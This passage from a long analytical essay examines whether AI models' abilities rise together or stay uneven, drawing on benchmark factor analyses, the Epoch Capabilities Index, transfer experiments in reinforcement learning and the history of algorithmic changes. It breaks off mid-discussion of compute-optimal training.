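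These figures come from Anthropic's own analysis of its Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people still have to supervise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the bottleneck by June.

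Automated researchers would also face the scoring problem that Reed describes. They could measure within hours whether a change improves a model's coding, but would need longer to learn whether it improves the model's business plans. Automation might therefore speed up work on the gaps that are already easiest to close and, at least for a while, make models spikier.

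## The view that scaling lifts all abilities together, and what correlated scores show

Ng and Reed expect that developers will still have to work on most new abilities separately. Others think each new ability will take less work, because a model trained on enough different things also gets better at things it wasn't trained on. If they are right, more computing power and broader training will improve all of a model's abilities, and developers won't need to supply a single missing ability or make thousands of separate fixes.

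Dario Amodei made this case to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 and called the "Big Blob of Compute". He thinks clever techniques matter very little and only about seven things do: the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable.

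The hypothesis allows for occasional algorithmic changes, since changing the objective is one. Amodei names two objectives that work at scale, predicting text and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning, and developers already use both.

### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

His main evidence is a change he saw first-hand with GPT-2. Earlier language models learned from narrow collections of text. GPT-1, as he remembers it, learned from about a billion words of literature, and getting better at literature did little to improve its predictions of other writing. GPT-2 trained on pages from all over the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task.

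Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. Contest scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees this pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

However, the comparison with GPT-2 depends on models improving at tasks they haven't practised, and steady gains on practised tasks don't show that they do. Scores also rise only with the logarithm of training, so if a doubling added five points, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as much training. GPT-2 learned from web text that already existed, but someone has to make each reinforcement learning environment or write a program that generates it. Reinforcement learning might need tasks as varied as that text before it generalises as widely,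 and it isn't clear where they would come from.

Patel repeated his objection that a good learner wouldn't need special environments for Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to supply variety rather than cover every skill, just as pre-training doesn't try to cover every way of putting words together. He conceded "a genuine puzzle" in how much more text models need than people, but guessed that it doesn't matter. A model starts from random parameters, while evolution has already wired much of a newborn's brain, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. He also counts what a model picks up from its context as real learning, since a million words would take a person days or weeks to read.

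Patel then asked why Amodei was so much surer about tasks with checkable answers than about other tasks, since people improve at both and a model that generalised well should too. Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His main technical doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to others, but that this generalisation might be incomplete. In that case, models would stay spiky for one of the reasons Toner gives.

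They also disagreed about learning on the job. Patel employs video editors who spend months learning what his audience likes. Models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, he said, but he has no way to coach them. Amodei answered that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the code base. Patel objected that a code base is an unusually complete written record, and most jobs may not have one. Amodei took this as support for his position, since reading had replaced six months of learning. They more or less agree about programming. The open question is how much of an editor's or a bookkeeper's job anyone could write down.

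Amodei thinks broad training and long contexts may be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses", but he added that "there may be gaps" in its abilities. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

The essayist Scott Alexander doesn't claim that scaling is enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from 2026, he argues that forecasters should extrapolate from it even if human-level AI turns out to need something new. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a time $t$ will probably last about as long again. In the usual version, the chance of waiting longer than a further time $x$ is

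$$P(\text{wait}>x)=\frac{t}{t+x}$$

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote. The formula gives an even chance that the next idea of that size arrives within nine years, and a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and a little over five. So even someone certain that language models are a dead end should take seriously the chance of another such advance in the next few years.

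He also expects little delay once someone has the idea. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they have now done that work. While language models keep improving with scale, laboratories have no reason to risk a different approach. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then progress at the old rate.

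A rule that needs only the age of the last breakthrough can't be very precise, and Alexander uses it mainly to show that "a new paradigm" doesn't mean "far away". The bigger problem for spikiness is that he extrapolates overall progress. A forecaster could predict the average score correctly every year without knowing whether models' legal work would catch up with their puzzle-solving.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

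Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is public evidence that abilities rise together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Models aren't all tested on the same benchmarks, so the index links them through the ones they share, much as an examiner could compare students who sat different exams if enough other students had sat both.

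The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and tests on a single scale. In the current version, Epoch AI gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $s_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model should score 50% when its capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model that improved from 140 to 150 would go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

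This complicates any argument from uneven progress. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI but with a difficulty of 170, the same ten-point improvement would raise the expected score from 0.2% to 1.5%. Fable 5.2's large gain on interactive puzzles and its tiny gain on legal work could therefore both come from one general improvement, if the legal test is much harder for models. They could equally come from separate work on puzzles, and a couple of scores on each test aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

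The formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index can't represent a model that is good at mathematics and bad at operating a computer. The formula would fit such a model poorly, because the model's actual scores would differ from the scores the formula predicts. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, reports that the fit is very good.

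### What is left after the general component

In late 2025, Burnham also analysed the scores using principal component analysis, which doesn't assume a single capability. The method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar (0.30 for the GPQA Diamond science questions, 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath), so it looks like general capability.

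The second component was only borderline distinguishable from chance. High scores on it went with relatively strong results in office tasks and computer use, and low scores with relatively strong results in video and advanced mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's looked at it and said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the lowest.

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce these data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once. The scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. He takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and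 its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. He filled the many gaps in his table of scores with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the profiles look more regular than they are.

Other researchers have also found a large general component. These studies take statistical methods that psychologists developed for people taking tests and apply them to models, an analogy that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats as mathematical, not cognitive. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance in another dataset, and up to three factors are above the level of random data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice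 for Reward Modeling* (2025), the first five components together account for about 97% of the variance in 32 benchmarks, but the researchers couldn't match all five to clear topics.

The highest figure comes from Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, who found that one component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. For people, he puts the typical figure at 40% to 60%. The percentage depends partly on the number of tests. If $K$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the first component's share is

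$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

With $r=0.5$, this is 60% for five tests and 51% for forty. That difference is too small to explain why Krakauer's figure is so much higher than Burnham's, since 90% from five tests requires an average correlation of nearly 0.9. The choice of tests probably matters more. Krakauer's five tests cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing short programs, while Burnham's include video, games and computer use. Leaving out the tests on which models differ most produces a stronger general factor.

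Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contains only four models, though, and he calls such results provisional. Models were also nearing the maximum score on some of the tests. Once every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so the correlations fall even if the models haven't specialised.

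He also removed the general component from the five-test data. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which he reads as specialisation hidden under the general factor. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because a model that is above its own general level on some tests has to be below it on others. With five tests of equal weight, the average would be −0.25 anyway. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, though 19 models is a small sample for such fine distinctions.

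### Size and release date

Models differ from people in that a newer or larger one is usually better at almost everything. Scores on different tests will therefore be correlated in any collection that mixes old and new models, or small and large ones.

In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If the two tests had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at $\sqrt{0.47\times0.72}$, or about 0.58. After he removed the trend over time, this pair correlated at 0.47 and the average pair at 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So release date explains part of the pattern, but much of it remains.

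Differences in model size also raise the correlations between scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted what each model's size predicted. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and size predicted nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns therefore considers the factor partly a stand-in for size.

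When Kearns let model size affect the abilities directly and let scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. He credits the split to a better treatment of size, but the S-shaped curve alone, with size left out, gave nearly the same result (41% and 37%). Whether one large factor appears may therefore depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

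Supporters of scaling can reasonably cite the findings about model size, because they expect size to improve every ability. The findings about release date are weaker evidence for their view, because a later date doesn't itself improve a model. Newer models had more computing power, but they also had better data, more training environments and more people working on each weakness, and the scores don't separate the effects of these changes.

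### Rising together without evening out

Two abilities can correlate perfectly across models even when each model's profile is very spiky. For example, three models could score 1, 2 and 3 on mathematics and −2, −1 and 0 on errands, measured in standard deviations from the human mean. The correlation would be exactly 1, and one component would account for all the variance. Yet each model would be three standard deviations better at mathematics than at errands, giving it a jaggedness index of 1.5. Calculating a correlation subtracts the models' average score on each test, which removes this gap.

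The Capabilities Index has the same limitation. If every model does badly on a test that people find easy, the index assigns that test a high difficulty, and the scores can still fit perfectly. Burnham's small second component therefore shows that models have similar profiles to each other, as Prunty and colleagues also found, but not that they resemble the human profile.

Time horizons keep this information because they measure tasks by how long they take people. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several fields. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models' 50% horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to more than three hours and were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

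If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, computer use would stay 21 to 27 months behind, and the ratio between them would stay the same. But most jobs don't need an unlimited horizon, so once computer use had passed, say, a full working day, the remaining gap would matter much less to an employer. Scaling could then bring every ability up to a useful level without making the profile more even, which is close to what Amodei expects. Not all horizons grow equally fast, though. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. That system isn't a general language model, so this is weak evidence about how well such a model would learn to drive.

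### Correlation without a common ability

Even after allowing for size and date, a strong general factor wouldn't prove that one ability lies behind the scores. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, such as small habits or pieces of knowledge, and people differ in how good each one is. A test score is the sum of whichever elements the test happens to use. One test draws on 600 of them at random and another on 400, so on average they share 240. Nothing else connects the two tests. If there are $N$ elements and the tests use shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them, the correlation is

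$$r=\frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N}\,\sqrt{p_2N}}=\sqrt{p_1p_2}$$

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation is about 0.49. The scores still seem to reflect one general ability when more tests are added. Ten tests that each use half of the elements all correlate at 0.5, and one component then accounts for 55% of the variance, which is a normal result for people. But only about one element in a thousand is used in all ten tests.

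In a language model, the elements could be something like the separate skills that Michaud and colleagues describe. Each test would have to use about 71% of them to reach the average correlation of 0.71 that Krakauer found after removing the trend over time. That is a lot for a random draw, but nearly all benchmarks require a model to read instructions in English, keep track of details and give an answer in the right format.

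Very different causes can therefore produce the same correlation, and they lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer improves one skill.

| What connects the two tests | How the correlation reaches 0.49 | Effect on the second test of improving everything the first one uses |
|---|---|---|
| One common ability | Each test correlates with it at 0.7 | The score rises as far as the common ability has improved |
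| Overlapping elements | The tests use 60% and 40% of the elements | 60% of the elements it uses improve |
| Release date | Each test correlates with it at 0.7 | None |

Overlapping elements also make the benefit lopsided. Improving all 600 elements of the first test improves 240 of the second test's 400, or 60%. Improving all 400 elements of the second test improves 240 of the first test's 600, or 40%. Broad skills would therefore help narrow ones more than the reverse, even though the correlation is 0.49 in both directions. To find out which skills are worth training, a developer has to train one and measure the others.

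## Whether training on one skill improves others

The number of separate improvements needed to even out a spiky profile depends largely on transfer. If training a model only on mathematics also makes it better at coding and planning, its developer can close several gaps with one improvement.

Amodei expects reinforcement learning on varied tasks to generalise as GPT-2's training did. Evidence that training on one skill improves many others would support him, and evidence that it improves only a few would count against him. The second result wouldn't settle whether Sutskever or Ng is right about the need for a new discovery, because experiments with current methods can't show what a new method would do.

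To isolate the effect of training in one domain, researchers train a copy of a model in that domain alone and compare its scores in other domains with the original's. They can't make this comparison with commercial models, because the developers change many things between releases. The experiments therefore use open-weight models, most with 2 to 14 billion parameters and the largest with 32 billion.

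### Mathematics and other reasoning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The table shows the average change in points across the four benchmarks in each group.

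| Benchmarks | Score before | Change after reinforcement learning | Change after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | +26.2 | +22.1 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | +20.8 | +15.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | +7.6 | −24.5 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model a lot of mathematics, but imitation badly damaged its other skills. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and its choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. They also examined more than 20 existing reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains, and those that had were usually trained with reinforcement learning.

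Two-thirds of the average gain of 20.8 points in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that test, the average gain is 9.5, which is weaker evidence of wide transfer. It's also doubtful that training on mathematics caused the rise. Another copy of the model, trained to imitate shorter solutions without extended reasoning, improved by less than five points in mathematics but still reached 69.3 on the planning test. A model fresh from pre-training may be able to solve a problem but not give the answer in a form that the grader accepts, and almost any practice at answering questions would help with that.

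In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables or simulation (working out what a program will do without running it). Training on other domains improved scores in mathematics, code and science, but logic, tables and simulation needed direct training for any substantial gain. In mathematics and code, these gains were mainly on the easier tests.

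Cheng and colleagues also tested models that other teams had built from the same Qwen2.5 starting points. The developers of one, the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, had trained it mainly on mathematics. It scored 47.5% on a mathematics contest, compared with 34.9% for a model that Cheng and colleagues had trained in all six domains. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, it scored 0.5%, compared with 45.2% for the six-domain model. The answer format may explain some of that gap, but a model that had learned to reason in general should have scored higher than 0.5%.

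Training on harder problems can make transfer worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained on mostly difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture, the mathematics contest score rose by 5.9 points, but the score on a test of basic programming fell by 9.2. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have chosen the harder problems.

Mathematics may also be a poor choice of training domain. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, ran a similar six-domain comparison with smaller models and found that mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least. Training on tables improved simulation by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics improved it by 5.0. The gain from tables is much larger than the results from Cheng and colleagues would suggest, so transfer seems to depend on the model and the problems as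 well as the subject.

Yang and colleagues also estimated transfer while training was under way. If $L_j$ is the model's error in domain $j$, $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients for two domains, and $\eta$ is a small step size, then a training step on domain $i$ changes the error in domain $j$ approximately as follows:

$$L_j(\theta-\eta g_i)\approx L_j(\theta)-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and practice in one domain reduces errors in the other; when they point in opposite directions, practice increases those errors. The product is a measurable version of the overlap in Shu and Wei's theory. Yang and colleagues used it to choose which domain to train on next, and average scores were up to 2.8 points higher than with a method that considered only where the model was currently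 learning. This shows that developers can exploit transfer, though the benefit here was modest.

### Agent tasks

Agents act repeatedly and respond to what happens, which is closer to most jobs than answering a question is. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in five text-based environments: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), Minecraft-style crafting (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld), and moving around a grid (BabyAI). These models had already learned to follow instructions, so the gains are less likely to come from learning how to answer.

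The next table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model's performance changed in each environment after training only in WebShop. The ratio divides each change by the gain in WebShop. The last column gives the gain from training a copy of the model directly in that row's environment.

| Environment | Score before | Change after WebShop training | Ratio to WebShop gain | Gain from direct training |
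|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (trained) | 28.6 | +57.9 | 1.00 | +57.9 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | +2.1 | 0.04 | +14.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | +7.1 | 0.12 | +47.3 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | −2.4 | −0.04 | +65.4 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | +12.2 | 0.21 | +21.8 |
| Average of the untrained four | 39.6 | +4.7 | 0.08 | +37.4 |

On average, the untrained environments gained about 8% as much as WebShop did. The last column is more useful for estimating how much separate work a developer would save. Training on WebShop produced more than half the improvement that direct training did in BabyAI, about a seventh in SearchQA and TextCraft, and none in ALFWorld. The other training environments gave similar results. Averaged over all five, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41.5 points in the environment it was trained on and 3.4 in the others.

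The exceptions help explain what carries over. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, because both tasks involve searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one picked out the important details. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list.

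Skills transferred far better within an environment. When the model was trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. So training can improve a model on much harder problems of the same kind while barely helping it with a different kind of work.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses instead of small gains. Their main comparison used copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through a round of imitation training. They trained each copy in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target). All twelve scores in the untrained environments fell, by an average of 4.4 points, while scores in the trained environments rose by 20 to 61 points.

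Differences between the starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' preparatory round covered WebShop, ALFWorld and the laboratory, so their model had recently learned skills it could lose. But scores also fell on Sokoban, which wasn't in that round.

The damage also depended on the training environment. Training in Sokoban or the laboratory harmed other skills less than training in ALFWorld did, even though a box puzzle looks much less like everyday life than a simulated household. Liu and colleagues think the less harmful environments gave the agent more information to sort through and required longer plans. This explanation is tentative because there were only four environments, but they tested part of it. When they added irrelevant details to the training tasks, such as the color of a wall, the total score in untrained environments was 6% to 43% higher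 than after ordinary training. After WebShop training with these distractions, the ALFWorld score was 25.8, compared with 17.0 after ordinary WebShop training and 21.9 at the start. Learning to ignore irrelevant details seems to be useful in many tasks, such as the problem of the undersized kiwis.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for wide transfer among agents in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They gave models a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with a command line, files and internet access. Strong models used it well without extra training, and GPT-5's mathematics score rose from 87.8 to 97.9. Weaker models often did worse with the sandbox than without it. The researchers then trained models on general questions, with the background material stored as files in the sandbox. They report gains in every domain they tested, including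 software engineering, which the training did not target. The models also got better at answering without the sandbox.

Reading files, running code and checking results are useful for almost any computer task, so practice at these should transfer more widely than practice at shopping. In Thomson's terms, they are elements that many tests share. However, a weak model that at first found the sandbox confusing would improve in every domain just by learning to use it, so the gains without the sandbox are better evidence of a broader change.

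### How gaps arise in small models

With a large model, it's hard to know what the training data contained or why the model fails on a nearby case. Both are much easier to work out with a small model, because the researcher can create every training example.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, the science writer Aatish Bhatia (2026) describes training a small GPT from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random boards, had an ordinary program solve each one, and trained the model to predict the program's next move. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 random test boards, nearly always with exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

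Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made several moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It did the same on a board that was already solved, where it only had to declare the puzzle finished. It was more than 97% confident in its first wrong moves.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include no easy ones. The training solutions still showed the model how to finish a million times, since every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. But that board always came after a badly scrambled start and a long series of moves. The model had learned to finish a long game without learning to recognise a nearly finished board, which a person would regard as the same skill.

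*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines the inner workings of even smaller networks, with about 40,000 parameters. Tsiokos gave the networks a series of boards, each with four weights distributed among five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 mattered. A high total turned a hidden switch on, a low total turned it off, and a total in between left it unchanged. The switch set the odds that the next board's slot 1 total would be low, middling or high, and the network had to predict those odds.

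On average, the predictions were almost perfect, with an error more than 30 times smaller than the test allowed. But on the worst of the unusual sequences Tsiokos constructed, the error was about as large as if the network had assumed the wrong switch position. In a later round with new networks, he checked all 24,435 possible combinations of totals. Between them, three networks misread 473 combinations, and in 433 of these cases the slot-1 total was at or next to a cutoff between categories.

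He also used a simple classifier to read the totals from the networks' internal activity. After the networks were trained, it could read the slot-1 total 97% to 98% of the time. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% afterward. When Tsiokos changed the task so that all five totals mattered, the classifier could read them all well. Training had therefore developed the one underlying skill that the task rewarded and made closely related ones harder to detect.

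Tsiokos was also testing his own Six Birds Theory, which predicts that a network trained on a higher-level task learns the level beneath it. His results support the prediction only partly, as he acknowledges. He used one family of tasks and three networks per condition, and he doesn't claim that large models behave the same way.

### New abilities or latent ones

When mathematics training improves a model's coding, the model may have learned something new about coding. It may also have had the skill since pre-training and just become more likely to use it. Researchers often try to tell these apart by giving the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

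$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts before training. It then has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60% per attempt, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution before training.

Yue and others found that original models caught up with their trained versions when both had enough attempts, according to Cheng and colleagues' six-domain study. Other researchers found that some models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, which can't teach mathematics. This effect was clearest in Qwen models, which are also used in most transfer experiments, so some of the apparent transfer is probably training drawing out skills the models already had.

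*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics problems with training on ordinary chat requests, where a separate model scored the answers. The chat training improved mathematics and code almost as much as the mathematics training did. It seems unlikely that the model learned that much new mathematics from chat. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training with an automatic checker produced limited gains on open-ended requests, and larger gains required a model to judge the answers. This supports Amodei's own doubt about whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over fully to tasks such as writing a novel.

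There is also evidence that training can add new abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that on contest mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model matched its trained version at 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did. On zebra puzzles, trained models of both sizes solved problems that the originals couldn't within the number of attempts tested. These results depend on how randomly the models choose their words, so Cheng and colleagues warn against treating them as a firm limit on what a model can do.

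The six-domain model had practised zebra puzzles directly, though. The clearest new ability in this study came from direct practice. Transfer between domains was clearest in mathematics, code and science, which the original models probably already knew well. These results weaken the case that practice in one area creates new skills in another.

The source of an improvement matters, even if someone using the model may not care about it, because latent skills can close only the gaps for which pre-training already supplied the knowledge. That knowledge doesn't include, for example, how a particular firm records its courier charges.

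### Practice that outsiders can't see

AI companies don't publish their training mixtures, so when a commercial model's improvement at a skill looks like transfer, it may come from training on that skill directly. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's robot skills extend to untrained tasks could be right, but nobody outside the company can check which of those tasks resembled the ones used in training.

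Kaj Sotala collected simple tasks, including a sliding puzzle, that models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini failed. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, he says he is certain that models could learn these tasks if they trained on them, but he was worried that all their other training hadn't been enough. In a passage that the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) quotes, he also wrote that later success on the same tasks wouldn't change his mind at all, because laboratories might read about the failures and fix them.

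His rule is sensible for the exact tasks he published, but it would be too strict for new ones. If a model also solved a wide range of puzzles that nobody had described before its release, direct practice would be a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, since a new puzzle can resemble thousands of practice tasks. For example, Bhatia could probably fix his model by adding some easy boards to its training, and it would then score perfectly on new easy boards without any general improvement.

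Open-weight models only partly solve this problem, because researchers control what they add but often don't know exactly what the original developer used. Cheng and colleagues could only infer that the Qwen2.5 models had been trained on more mathematics and code than logic puzzles. A laboratory could provide better evidence by leaving one kind of task out of training entirely and publishing the model's scores on it before and after training.

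### Model size and variety of training

The studies show little sign that transfer grows with model size. In the agent experiments, the average gain in untrained environments was 3.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 for the 7-billion one. These gains were about 7% and 8% of the gains in the trained environment, and the share rose only because the larger model had less room to improve there. Cheng and colleagues likewise found very similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Frontier models may behave differently, since larger models might draw on skills that smaller ones lack.

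The evidence that varied training helps is somewhat better. Yang and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six domains beat training on any one of them, even when the test covered only the specialised model's own domain. Cheng and colleagues also found that mixed training matched or beat specialised training, although their mixture contained six times as many problems. These results show that different skills can improve together without interfering with each other, but not that the gains transfer to new domains, because the mixture included every domain on the test.

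Xi and colleagues also trained a model in two environments and tested it in some others. Training in WebShop alone had improved the TextCraft score by 7 points, and adding a second environment increased the gain to between 10 and 16 points, depending on the environment. But adding an environment can also lower scores. When BabyAI was added to TextCraft training, the WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0.

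Cheng and colleagues also tested their model on two general benchmarks outside its six training domains. At 7 billion parameters, it did slightly worse on both than the best of the more specialised models. At 32 billion, it was level on one and 5.5 points ahead on the other, LiveBench. This would fit with varied training starting to help in larger models, but it is a single comparison between models whose training also differed in other ways.

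Six domains also offer far less variety than Amodei has in mind. To test his prediction, researchers could train copies of a large model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, keep the total amount of training the same, and test every copy on the same unfamiliar tasks. The copies with more varied training should do better if Amodei is right, but all of them should do about equally badly if Reed is right.

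## What past algorithmic changes did to the whole profile

Earlier algorithmic changes can show what a new method did to a model's abilities, which transfer experiments cannot. If one change could lift most of a model's abilities, there should be some sign of it in the history of the transformer (2017), compute-optimal training (2022) or reasoning models (2024). Today's frontier models build on all three and are far better than the models that introduced them.

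### The transformer

Before 2017, the standard language model was a recurrent network, usually of a type called an LSTM. It read a text one word at a time and carried forward a summary of fixed size, so by the end of a long document, later words had crowded out much of the beginning. A transformer instead keeps information about every earlier word and can consult any of it directly. For each word $i$, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then mixes the values of the words so far:

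$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $o_i$ is the result for word $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. A close match between query and key produces a large weight, no matter how far apart the words are. Researchers call this step attention. During training, a transformer can also process all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

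*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the transformer's benefit from about 230 language models, a little under half of them transformers. The transformer typically cut the avoidable part of the loss by only 4.6%. But loss falls slowly as training grows, so an older design would have needed about 7.2 times as much computing power to match it (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). On one French translation test, a transformer used about a sixtieth as much computing power as a 2014 system to match its performance.

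These results cover text prediction and translation. Researchers couldn't have compared broad profiles before and after the change, because the models of 2017 couldn't attempt most of today's tests. The benefit seems to have been both wide and uneven. Researchers soon adopted transformers for images as well as text, so the change was useful well beyond its original problem. But Ho and colleagues note that the advantage may be larger on long passages than on short ones, and that older architectures can be more efficient in very small models.

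The transformer also doesn't explain why GPT-2 generalised so much better than GPT-1, the change that impressed Amodei, because both models were transformers.

### Compute-optimal training

With a fixed budget of computing power, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on a lot. In the formula that Ho and colleagues start from, the loss is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

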